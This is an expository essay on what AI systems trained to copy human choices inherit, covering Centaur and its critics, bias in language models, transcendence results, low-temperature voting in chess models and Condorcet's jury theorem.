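Collecting more data doesn't reduce the squared bias of 36. If a machine gives the average estimate of $n$ people who answered independently, its expected squared distance from the whole population's average is $9/n$, and its expected squared error about the job is $36 + 9/n$. These figures are 1 and 37 with nine people, and 0.01 and 36.01 with 900. The extra data bring the machine's estimate very close to the population's average of 14 days, which is still six days less than the job takes.

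A designer who knew that people underestimate by six days could add six to each estimate. To discover the error, she would have to compare the estimates with how long the jobs took, which a record of estimates doesn't include.

The problem is worse when we observe only what people do and have to work out what they were trying to achieve. The student who missed the deadline may have wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work. Or he may have overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. The second explanation is absurd, but his behaviour fits it equally well. Shah and colleagues describe a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that this is always so. Let $\pi$ be a person's observed behaviour in a situation $w$. For any goal $r'$ we care to name, we can define a way of planning, $D'$, that produces $\pi$ whatever the goal is:

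$$D'(w, r') = \pi \quad \text{for every } r'.$$

Any goal fits a person's behaviour perfectly under some assumption about how the person plans. Even an expert's behaviour fits the assumption that she wants the opposite of what she achieves and is as bad as possible at getting what she wants.

Shah and colleagues tried to solve this problem by adding assumptions. In one version, the observer already knows what people want in some tasks and uses those tasks to learn their biases. In another, the observer assumes that people choose close to optimally. The researchers tested both versions on simulated people with known biases, navigating a grid towards rewards. Learning the biases sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network used to learn them introduced errors that outweighed the gain. Both assumptions also add outside information about how well people choose.

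### Choices that contradict each other

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine a disease outbreak that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group of 152 people chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another 155 people chose between the same options described in terms of deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die, and the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

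| Description | Chose the certain outcome | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| People saved | 72% | 28% |
| People who die | 22% | 78% |

A faithful copy of human choices picks the certain outcome 72% or 22% of the time depending on the wording, so whoever words the question strongly influences the answer. If the majority choice were always the better programme, the certain outcome would be both better and worse than the gamble.

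One could object that neither programme is better, since each saves 200 people on average. In that case neither majority is wrong, but we can't learn from either which programme to prefer. Another objection is that some people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. They would then be comparing different outcomes in the two versions and might not be contradicting themselves. This is a fair defence, but to use it we have to find out how people understood the question, and we can't learn that from the percentages.

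Contradictions also appear over time. Shah and colleagues give the example of choosing between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. People typically prefer to wait for the larger sum, but when the 30 days are up, they sometimes take the $100. A model that copies these choices would also plan to wait and then sometimes take the $100.

A group can also be inconsistent when every member is perfectly consistent. Suppose three friends rank three holidays as follows.

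| Friend | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Coast | Mountains | City |
| Ben | Mountains | City | Coast |
| Carla | City | Coast | Mountains |

Two of the three prefer the coast to the mountains, two prefer the mountains to the city, and two prefer the city to the coast. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so we can't use them to rank the holidays.

Suppose a machine copies the friends' pooled choices between each pair of holidays. It has a ticket to the coast, and a travel agent offers to swap it for the city for a small fee. The machine accepts with probability two-thirds. If it does, the agent offers to swap the city for the mountains, and then the mountains for the coast, each time for another fee. The machine accepts all three offers with probability $(2/3)^3$, or about 30%, and ends up with its original ticket after paying three fees. None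 of the friends would accept all three, because Ana would refuse the first swap, Carla the second and Ben the third.

This happens because the machine treats each offer as a new situation. If it had data on whole sequences of choices, and copied how people choose given what they chose before, it would never accept all three swaps, because no friend does. Copying longer sequences can therefore prevent contradictions that come only from pooling different people's choices, but not those of people who really are inconsistent.

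### When an apparent bias is a good choice

Some apparent mistakes may be good uses of limited time and information. A person who recognises the name of only one of two cities may guess that it is the larger one, and she will often be right. *An ecological perspective to cognitive limits* (Gaissmaier, Schooler and Mata, 2008) summarises research on simple strategies that use little information but can be quite successful, depending on the environment and on abilities such as recognising names. A critic who sees only that she ignored everything else about the cities will wrongly call her choice a bias.

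Binz and colleagues found shortcuts of this kind when they used Centaur to help analyse a consumer experiment. People chose between two products, each rated by four experts who were not equally reliable. The rule that best explained their choices combined two shortcuts that are reasonable when time is short: counting the positive ratings and following the most reliable expert.

If a shortcut is good because it saves people effort, a machine may not have the same reason to use it. A machine that can weigh all four ratings with almost no effort gains very little by ignoring some of them. Whether a shortcut works also depends on where people use it. Guessing that the familiar city is larger works when large cities get more attention, but it would fail for a list of small towns famous for their festivals. The designer of a copy therefore has to know why the shortcut worked for people and whether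 the same conditions hold for the machine.

Attitudes to risk are a harder case. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, discuss two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In the first, people choose between a guaranteed $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Most people take the guaranteed $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

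According to expected utility theory, a person should give each outcome a number $u$ and choose the gamble with the highest average. Taking the certain million means that

$$u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.89\,u(1) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

which simplifies to $0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$. Taking the chance of $5 million in the second choice requires exactly the opposite, so no set of numbers fits both.

According to expected utility theory, most people are making a mistake. But they may reasonably care more about avoiding a bad outcome than the theory allows, and Clatterbuck and colleagues treat such choices as expressing an attitude to risk. The gambles differ in their outcomes, unlike the descriptions of the disease programmes, so people have a difference to care about. Whether the common pattern is a defect depends on whether expected utility is the right standard for rational choice, which philosophers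 and economists dispute.

### Centaur and its critics

Centaur is the largest of these attempts to copy how people choose, and it successfully copies their limitations too. On people outside its training data, its average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the language model it was built on and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. A loss of 0.44 means that it typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the response a person made.

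In one experiment in Binz and colleagues' paper, participants predicted the moves of either other people or an artificial player in economic games. The researchers had matched the two kinds of player statistically. Centaur predicted the human moves correctly 64% of the time but the artificial ones only 35%, much like the original participants. Binz and colleagues count this as a success, which it is for a model of people, but it would be a failure if the aim were to predict the artificial player.

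*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a paper critical of Centaur, also concludes that the model "replicates the structure of human suboptimal behaviour", based on the learning task in which Centaur reproduced the mixture of habit and planning. But copying people in these experiments did not worsen Centaur's performance on the standard machine-learning tests that Binz and colleagues also ran, and sometimes improved it.

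Other critics doubt that Centaur is a faithful copy. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish between a model predicting a person's next choice from her earlier ones and a model producing a whole series of choices by itself. They illustrate this with a game in which one of two options pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap halfway through. A model that predicts people will repeat their last choice is right most of the time, because people rarely switch. But if the model plays the game by itself, it keeps choosing the same option even after the odds swap.

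When they ran Centaur this way, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. In a card-sorting test from outside its training data, it made substantially more errors than people, both by sticking with an old rule after the rule had changed and by losing track of the correct one. It also failed to reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more turns left. The evidence from the swap game is the weakest, because the researchers compared Centaur with a simulated learner instead of real people. On the exploration task, Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur scored about as well as people (54.12 points on average, against 52.78) and explored in a similar way. The two teams used different measures, and a model can have a similar average score to people while making a different pattern of choices.

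In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur fitted people best and replaced the instructions with an instruction to always choose the letter J. A model that followed this instruction would no longer have matched people's choices. Centaur's predictions got worse, but were still better than the specialised models' predictions on all four tasks. Liu and Ding suggest that Centaur relies on surface cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat their last response.

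Centaur may be able to match people's choices without using the information that led people to make them. This matters even when the people chose well. A person who picks an option because the instructions make it the best one will change her choice when the instructions change, but a copy that relies on her habit of repeating herself may not.

Researchers who simulate people have good reason to want a copy that makes human mistakes. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) describes a system that runs experiments on Centaur instead of human participants, simulating 25 people in each experiment, and then tests the resulting theories against data from real people. A version of Centaur that always chose the best option would be useless for this purpose.

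### Where language models get their biases

Centaur's designers deliberately trained it on people's choices. Ordinary language models first learn from human writing, in pretraining, and developers then tune them on examples of instructions and good responses. "TruthfulQA", a 2021 paper, introduced a test built around common misconceptions and reported that the largest models were generally the least truthful. But OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 improved greatly on the test after training on human feedback. Tuning can evidently reduce some of the errors that models pick up from human writing, though it may also add new ones.

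Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning. They took two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated this with three random seeds, because chance can change the results of training. They then tested the models for 32 biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what percentage of a budget it would allocate, with and without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The score for each bias runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model shifts in the direction expected of people.

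Models with the same pretraining had more similar bias scores than models tuned on the same data, which suggests that the biases came mainly from pretraining. A silhouette score is close to 1 when groups are tight and well separated and close to 0 when they overlap. It was 0.104 when the models were grouped by pretraining, 0.028 when grouped by instruction data, and 0.014 when grouped at random. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

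This is good evidence that pretraining matters more than the choice of instruction data, but the groups are loose, since 0.104 is much closer to 0 than to 1. The two main models differ in both architecture and training text, so the experiment can't show that human writing caused the difference.

Some of the biases were not visible before tuning. One of the tests measures whether a model judges an argument by how believable its conclusion is. Before tuning, T5 scored −0.03 and OLMo 0.04, so neither showed much bias. After their original tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most versions of each model were still biased in the same direction as its original tuned version. They attribute this to a hidden tendency that pretraining leaves and tuning brings out. That fits the results, but OLMo's negative score is the reverse of the human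 bias, so the model cannot have got it simply by copying how people reason.

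## Why a faithful copy scores like the average chooser

Since a faithful copy makes people's good choices and their mistakes as often as they do, its average score is the average of theirs.

In the running example of options A, B and C, the copy's expected value, meaning its average score over many choices, is

$$0.1(1) + 0.6(0.5) + 0.3(0) = 0.40.$$

Suppose the shares come from ten people, each of whom always picks one option. One person scores 1, six score 0.5 and three score 0, so their average is 0.40, the same as the copy's. That is less than half the best option's score, and seven of the ten people score higher than the copy.

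### The proof

Zhang and colleagues prove this for any group of choosers. They imagine $k$ experts, a word they use for anyone who supplies choices, good or bad. Whenever a situation comes up, one expert, drawn at random, makes the choice. If expert $i$ picks option $a$ with probability $p_i(a)$, the choice distribution is the average

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(a).$$

The learner has unlimited data and can set its probabilities however it likes, so minimising cross-entropy loss makes it an exact copy of $p$. Write $v(a)$ for the value of option $a$, and $V(p)=\sum_a p(a)\,v(a)$ for the expected value of choosing according to $p$. Then

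$$V(p) = \sum_a \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} p_i(a)\right) v(a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} V(p_i).$$

The second step only changes the order of the additions. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so at least one expert scores at least as well as the copy. The same holds when we average over many situations, whichever ones we test. This is Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 1. They use "transcendence" to mean that a model outscores its best expert. The proposition rules this out for a copy that samples according to its probabilities, but not for one that favours its most likely choice.

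A copy that matches the average score may not match a typical person's score. If one person in ten always picked A and the other nine always picked C, the copy would score 0.1, higher than nine of the ten. If all ten people mixed the options in the same 10–60–30 proportions, each would score 0.40, the same as the copy.

The proof relies on each option having a fixed value, however often the chooser picks it. This isn't true in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who learns your habits. Suppose one player always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. The opponent soon beats each of them every time. A copy of all three picks each move with equal probability, so the opponent can't predict its moves and can do no better than break even on average. The copy therefore scores higher than every player it learned from.

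### What imitation guarantees

Real copies are never exact, so it helps to know how much an error in the probabilities can cost. The total variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability you would have to move to turn one into the other:

$$e = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|.$$

If a copy $q$ is at distance $e$ from the choosers, then

$$|V(q) - V(p)| \le e\,(v_{\max} - v_{\min}),$$

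where $v_{\max}$ and $v_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest values of any option. The reason is simple. Moving a small amount of probability from one option to another changes the expected value by that amount times the difference between the two options' values, and no difference is larger than the full range. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, use this bound for values between 0 and 1.

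The values in the running example also run from 0 to 1, so no copy's score can differ from 0.40 by more than $e$.

| Copy's picks of A, B and C | Distance $e$ | Expected value | Difference from 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 60%, 30% | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0%, 60%, 40% | 0.1 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 0.1 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 0.3 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.35 |
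| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.9 | 1.00 | +0.60 |

This guarantee is useful if the choosers are good. If a surgeon's decisions are excellent, a close copy's decisions will be nearly as good on average. But the bound limits improvement as well as harm. In the example, a copy within 0.1 of the people scores between 0.30 and 0.50, while the best option is worth 1.

Joshi and colleagues also show how the guarantee improves with data. Suppose a learner has $N$ candidate models, one of which matches the demonstrator exactly, and it selects the one that makes $m$ recorded choices most probable. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected value falls short of the demonstrator's by no more than

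$$\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(2N/\delta)}{m}}.$$

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 choices and 95% confidence, the shortfall is at most 0.08. If the demonstrator always makes a best choice, the bound no longer has a square root and falls to about 0.006.

Small errors can add up when each choice leads to the next. If a self-driving car drifts slightly off the line that human drivers take, it reaches positions they never recorded and has no examples of how to recover. A copy with a 1% chance of straying at each of 100 steps will stray at least once in 63% of its runs. In older analyses, the possible loss grew with the square of the number of steps when every step carried its own reward.

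Foster and colleagues show that this growth isn't inevitable. They assume that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the learner uses one model for every step and trains it with log loss. If the total reward for a run stays within a fixed range, their limit on the shortfall doesn't depend on the length of the run. In their tests, the shortfall did not grow with run length for a simulated walking robot, over runs of 50 to 500 steps, and it shrank slightly in an Atari game. A copy of a bad driver could still have a shortfall of zero, because the shortfall is measured against the driver being copied.

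### When skilled people answer the questions they are good at

Proposition 1 assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer any given question, but lawyers write more about law than other people do. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) shows how a model trained on such data can outperform everyone who supplied it.

A hypothetical lawyer gets 90% of legal questions right but only 30% of cryptography questions, and a hypothetical cryptographer has the opposite scores. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, each scores 60%. The copy's score depends on which of them answered which questions in its training data.

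| Share of answers in each field that come from its specialist | Copy's score on the test |
|---|---|
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 78% |
| 100% | 90% |

When a lawyer and a cryptographer each supply 80% of the answers in their own field, the copy scores higher overall than either of them, even though it has no information about which answers are right. On legal questions alone, its score is still an average over the people who answered, and at 78% it is below the lawyer's 90%. The copy scores higher overall because the average gives more weight to the lawyer on legal questions and to the cryptographer on cryptography questions.

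The top row shows the opposite effect. If people talk most about what they know least, a faithful copy does worse than either of them.

Abreu and colleagues state a condition that must hold before a copy of two experts, $a$ and $b$, can beat both. Let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the shares of answers to a question that come from each expert, and $r_a$ and $r_b$ the experts' expected scores on it. Averaged over the test questions, the copy's lead over $a$ is $E[g_b(r_b - r_a)]$, and its lead over $b$ is $E[g_a(r_a - r_b)]$. Both leads have to be positive, so their sum must be too:

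$$E[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)] > 0.$$

In other words, each expert must tend to answer more of the questions on which they are the better of the two. In the example, this quantity is 0.36 when specialists supply 80% of the answers in their fields, zero when they supply half, and −0.36 when they supply 20%.

A copy can meet the condition and still score lower than the best individual. Suppose a test has equal numbers of law and cryptography questions. The lawyer scores 90% on law and 80% on cryptography, while the cryptographer scores 50% on law and 70% on cryptography. If the lawyer supplies 80% of the legal answers and half of the cryptography answers, the condition holds, but the copy scores 78.5% and the lawyer scores 85%. A copy cannot outscore someone who is at least as good as everyone else on every question.

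Unequal contributions from experts can break Zhang and colleagues' result only if each expert's share of the data changes from one question to another. Zhang and colleagues had suggested that unequal contributions alone might be enough. But if one person writes half the answers on every subject, the copy's score is a weighted average that leans towards that person's score, and it still can't exceed the best individual score.

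Abreu and colleagues tested the idea with simulated experts. They built a network of invented facts and divided it into 5,000 clusters. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. An expert wrote down a fact from a cluster with probability $\alpha s + (1-\alpha)$, where $s$ was the expert's accuracy on that cluster, so a higher $\alpha$ kept experts closer to subjects they knew. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a million paragraphs of this writing. With enough experts, the model could become almost perfectly accurate, and it did better as $\alpha$ rose from 0.8 to 1.

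A simplified calculation shows how much self-selection alone can improve accuracy. Suppose one expert in 100 knows a particular fact and the other 99 are wrong about it. With $\alpha = 1$, only the expert who knows writes anything, so a faithful copy is always right. With $\alpha = 0.8$, that expert still always writes, but each of the other 99 writes a false version a fifth of the time. About 5% of the statements are then true, so a faithful copy would be right about 5% of the time. That is five times the accuracy of an expert who knows 1% of the facts, but still very low. By default, Abreu and colleagues took the model's most likely answer instead of sampling, so some of the accuracy in their experiment may come from that.

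### When the context reveals who is choosing

A copy can also use clues about who is speaking. If every answer in the training data comes with its author's profession, a faithful copy will answer as lawyers do when the context mentions a lawyer. A user who asks for a lawyer's answer to each legal question and a cryptographer's answer to each question about codes will get 90% right, even if the data contains as many answers from lawyers as from cryptographers on each subject. But she has to know which profession to ask for, and she can't learn that from how often each answer occurs.

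The clues can be implicit. Zhang and colleagues found that their chess model's internal representation of a game reflected who was playing as well as who was winning. A copy that can recognise weak players from their earlier moves should continue their games with weak moves, since those players would.

### Questions that nobody has answered

The average-chooser result does not cover situations in which people have made no choices, because there is no distribution to copy. A model can sometimes do well in these situations by combining what different people know. For example, one person may know which company makes a certain drug and another may know who founded that company, while nobody knows both.

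Abreu and colleagues tested a language model with one billion parameters on questions of this kind about invented facts. It got 34% right, compared with 20% for guessing from simple patterns in the data, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. No single expert could have answered these questions. The researchers could mark the answers because they had built the network of facts themselves. Without it, they would have needed another way to tell which answers were right.

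### Copying only the best choosers

A designer can raise the average by leaving out the bad choosers. If she removes the three people who picked C, the copy's score rises from 0.40 to $4/7$, or about 0.57. If she keeps only the person who picked A, it rises to 1.

To do this, she has to know who the good choosers are. That is easy in chess, because players have ratings based on the results of their games, not on how popular their moves are. Zhang and colleagues used these ratings to filter about a billion human games from the website Lichess. They kept the players below a certain rating to see whether a model could surpass them, but somebody who wanted a strong copy could keep the players above it.

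Most decisions don't come with ratings, and a designer can't substitute how often people choose each option. If the designer kept only the people who agree most often with everybody else, the running example would keep the six people who picked B and lose the one who picked A. The copy's score would rise to 0.5, but only because B happens to be worth more than the average choice. If C had been the most popular option, the same method would have selected the worst choosers.

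Even excellent choosers may be the wrong people to copy. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero project compared a network trained on human games of Go with one that learned by playing against itself. The first was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught network played better. The rules of Go determine who wins each game, so self-play gave the network information that a record of popular moves leaves out. The network could improve by choosing moves that led to wins, whether or not people played them.

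### When several answers are right

A learner can choose well without matching the distribution of people's choices. Suppose an expert always acts optimally but flips a coin whenever two actions are equally good. A copy that always takes the first of the two will disagree with her in half of those cases, but its choices will be just as good as hers.

In *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, Syed and Schapire use this example to explain why good experts are easier to imitate. A copy's error rate is the share of choices on which it disagrees with the expert. For an arbitrary expert, the paper's limit on the value a copy loses is proportional to the square root of the error rate, so halving the limit requires cutting the error rate to a quarter. For an optimal expert, the limit is proportional to the error rate itself, so halving the error rate is enough.

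Joshi and colleagues argue that a question usually has many correct answers, any one of which is enough. For example, a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad has an enormous number of correct written solutions, which differ in method, wording and punctuation. A student needs only one for full marks, and it doesn't matter whether she produces each solution as often as other students do.

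They also prove that matching the demonstrator can be impossible even when answering well is trivial. Suppose there are 2,000 yes-or-no questions for which both answers are correct. The demonstrator has a fixed answer to each question, but her answers follow no pattern. After 1,000 demonstrations, a learner has seen at most half the questions and can only guess how she would answer the others. Its total variation distance from her averages one half on those unseen questions, and therefore at least one quarter across all 2,000, even though every answer it gives is correct.

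Training a model to match the demonstrations can even lead to bad answers. In one construction by Joshi and colleagues, a single question has 20 possible answers, and a learner is unsure which of two rulebooks determines the correct ones.

| Answers | Rulebook 1 | Rulebook 2 (the true one) |
|---|---|---|
| $y$ | Correct | Correct |
| $a_1$ to $a_9$ | Correct | Wrong |
| $b_1$ to $b_{10}$ | Wrong | Correct |

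The demonstrator always answers $y$. The learner may choose between two models, each of which picks at random among the answers that one rulebook accepts. Rulebook 1 accepts ten answers, so its model gives $y$ with probability 1/10. Rulebook 2 accepts eleven, so its model gives $y$ with probability 1/11. After $m$ demonstrations, the likelihoods of the two models are

$$\left(\frac{1}{10}\right)^m \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\frac{1}{11}\right)^m.$$

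The first is always larger, so a learner that maximises likelihood chooses the model for the wrong rulebook, and more data only makes the choice more decisive. That model is right one time in ten, while the demonstrator is always right. Adding more answers to each rulebook can bring the model's accuracy as close to zero as we like.

A learner that thought about the rulebooks directly would simply answer $y$, because both of them accept it.

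A faithful copy would answer $y$ every time and be right, so this example doesn't show that exact copying fails. The learner fails because neither of the models it can choose matches the demonstrator. In another of Joshi and colleagues' constructions, the learner can match every demonstration exactly, but the demonstrations don't determine what it will do on new questions. The only correct answer to every question is 0, but the learner's assumptions also allow 0 and 1 to both be correct. A model that answers 0 on every question it has seen and 1 on all the others has the highest possible likelihood, so the learner may end up with it.

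Joshi and colleagues' alternative keeps a list of possible rulebooks and gives each one a weight of 1 to begin with. For each new question:

1. The learner gives the answer that has the most total weight behind it.
2. It then sees the demonstrator's answer, but nobody tells it whether its own answer was right.
3. It discards every rulebook that rejects the demonstrator's answer.
4. It doubles the weight of every rulebook that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects its own.

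If the demonstrator is always right, this method makes very few mistakes. The total weight never rises, because the learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it. The rulebooks that accept its answer but not the demonstrator's, all of which it discards, must therefore weigh at least as much as the ones it doubles. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true rulebook, which after $M$ mistakes is $2^M$. This can't exceed the total weight, which began at the number of rulebooks, $N$. So

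$$2^M \le N, \qquad\text{or}\qquad M \le \log_2 N.$$

With 1,000 rulebooks, the learner makes at most nine mistakes, however many questions it answers.

The method does better because it starts with more information. It needs a list of standards that includes the right one, and the demonstrations have to be correct. It is also far from practical for language models, because in its plain form it stores a weight for every candidate standard, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the model that represents them. Joshi and colleagues extend the method to demonstrators who sometimes choose badly, but the extended version guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the demonstrator.

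## What changes when the copy takes the most common choice

A faithful copy samples from people's choices, so it makes the bad ones as often as they do. An engineer can change this without any further training by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how closely a model's picks follow its probabilities. At temperature $\tau$, a model with probabilities $p(a)$ picks option $a$ with probability

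$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}.$$

At temperature 1, the formula gives $p(a)$. At 0.5, it squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which favours the options that were already likely. As the temperature approaches 0, the model picks its likeliest option almost every time. For a faithful copy, that is the option people pick most often. A near-zero temperature therefore works like a vote among the choosers, which an option can win with less than half the votes.

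| Temperature | A (worth 1) | B (worth 0.5) | C (worth 0) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 78.3% | 19.6% | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 94.0% | 5.9% | 0.47 |
| Near 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |

The score in the running example rises from 0.40 to 0.50 because the copy stops picking worthless C. But the copy also stops picking A, which keeps the score from rising above 0.50. If B and C swapped shares, so that 60% of people picked C, lowering the temperature would reduce the copy's score from 0.25 to 0.

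### When the vote beats every voter

A copy that takes the most common choice scores 0.50, which is better than the average person, but the one person in ten who picks A scores 1. The most common choice can outscore every individual only if people make their mistakes in different cases.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a copy cannot outscore its best expert by sampling. They also proved that the copy outscores every expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would do so by always taking its most likely option (Proposition 2). So we need to know when people's most common choices are better than the best person's.

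Proposition 3 covers a single expert who knows the right answer but sometimes guesses at random. Suppose each question has four possible answers and she guesses nine times in ten. She is right 32.5% of the time ($0.1 + 0.9/4$) and gives each of the wrong answers 22.5% of the time. The right answer is still her most common one, so a copy of her sampled at near-zero temperature is right every time.

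In Proposition 4, several experts each know one field and guess in the others. Imagine a lawyer, a doctor and an engineer taking a test with four possible answers to each question and a third of the questions from each field. Each of them scores

$$\frac{1}{3}\times 1 + \frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

When we pool the experts' answers to any one question, the right answer makes up half of them and each wrong answer makes up one sixth. A faithful copy scores 50%, the same as each expert, while a copy at near-zero temperature scores 100%.

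Both results depend on the wrong answers being scattered. Suppose the woman who guesses gave the same wrong answer every time she was wrong. That answer would make up 67.5% of her answers, so the low-temperature copy would never be right, even though she is right about a third of the time.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues explain the idea with a story about Ben, who has never played chess and faces a decent opponent in front of a packed auditorium. The audience are weak players who want him to win, and on each of his turns they all shout a move. Each blunders now and then, but they rarely make the same blunder at once. If Ben always plays the move he hears most, he will play better than anyone in the audience.

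To test this, the researchers trained small language models, with 50 million parameters each, on written records of the Lichess games. The records included the moves and results, but not the rules, the board or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three levels of difficulty, and lost a game if it could not produce a legal move in five attempts.

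At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500 (the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the first), far above that of any player whose games they had learned from. The third model did not surpass the players it had learned from.

To find where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players and used Stockfish to estimate its chance of winning after each possible move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance from 37.8% to about 40%. In some positions the gain was more than five percentage points, which fits the idea that the vote helps mainly by avoiding occasional blunders. The model chose the move Stockfish rated best 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Some of its other moves were probably nearly as good, but a vote among weak players evidently avoids terrible moves much more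 reliably than it finds the best one.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000, whereas a player rated 1000 is like a noisy version of one rated 1500. Better players may have fewer scattered errors for the vote to remove. As evidence, the researchers found that people's moves in positions that came up often varied least in the data that included players up to 1500.

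This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It comes from three models, and the researchers could measure variety only in common positions, which exclude most of the middle of the game. Less variety could also mean that stronger players agree on good moves. Showing that the vote failed because of shared mistakes would require checking how often players made the same bad move.

Zhang and colleagues say that they have no evidence of new abstract reasoning, "just denoising of errors", and no evidence that a model could find solutions that a human expert could not. They also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers in a reading test, but the models' input included the passages they were asked about.

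### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed how a majority vote can be more reliable than the individual voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes his theorem and its modern successors. Suppose a group votes on two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has the same probability $p > 1/2$ of choosing correctly. As the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), the majority's probability of being right rises and approaches 1.

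With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if all three are, which has probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$, or if exactly two are, which has probability $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.432$. That makes 64.8%. With 101 voters, the probability is

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{101-k} \approx 0.98.$$

If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives the majority about a 2% chance of being right, because voting magnifies a tendency to be wrong as well as a tendency to be right.

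If a huge crowd meets the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem, its majority choice is almost certainly right. One of those conditions is that people are right more often than not on the kind of question at hand. We can't learn that by counting their votes, so frequency alone can't certify the choice.

Suppose 61 people vote for one answer and 40 for the other, and that before the vote we thought both answers equally likely to be right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, each vote for an answer multiplies the odds that it is right by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. The leading answer is 21 votes ahead, so the odds that it is right are $1.5^{21}$, or nearly 5,000 to 1. If each voter is instead right 40% of the time, the same votes make the odds nearly 5,000 to 1 that the leading answer is wrong.

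The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists independently of the vote, so it does not support the view that winning the vote makes an answer correct.

### Errors that voters share

Even when people are usually right, their errors are rarely independent. A secret ballot stops jurors from copying one another, but they have all heard the same witnesses. If the main witness is a convincing liar, most of them will reach the same wrong verdict.

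The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a newer theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann that allows for this. They assume that voters are independent given everything that influences them all, such as the evidence, and that the evidence favours the truth more often than it misleads. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability does not approach certainty. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence favours the truth, plus half the probability that it favours neither side.

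For example, suppose the evidence is good in 90% of trials and misleading in the other 10%. Each juror is right 70% of the time when the evidence is good and 30% of the time when it is misleading, or 66% of the time overall. If the jurors' errors were independent, a majority of 101 jurors would be right in more than 99.9% of trials. Instead, the majority is right in about 90% of trials, and adding another thousand jurors would not help, because the majority almost always gets the misleading cases wrong.

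Averages have the same weakness. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* recounts that in 1907 Francis Galton found the median guess of an ox's weight at a county fair was within 1% of the truth. But in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, Stafford describes a crowd of more than 5,000 people whose accuracy depended heavily on the question. Their average guess for the height of the Eiffel Tower was 344.4 metres, not far from the true 324, but their average guess for the number of Roman emperors was 19.5, when the answer was 134. Stafford suspects that people counted the famous emperors they could remember. Somebody in the crowd probably knew roughly how many there were, but one good guess barely changes an average of 5,000.

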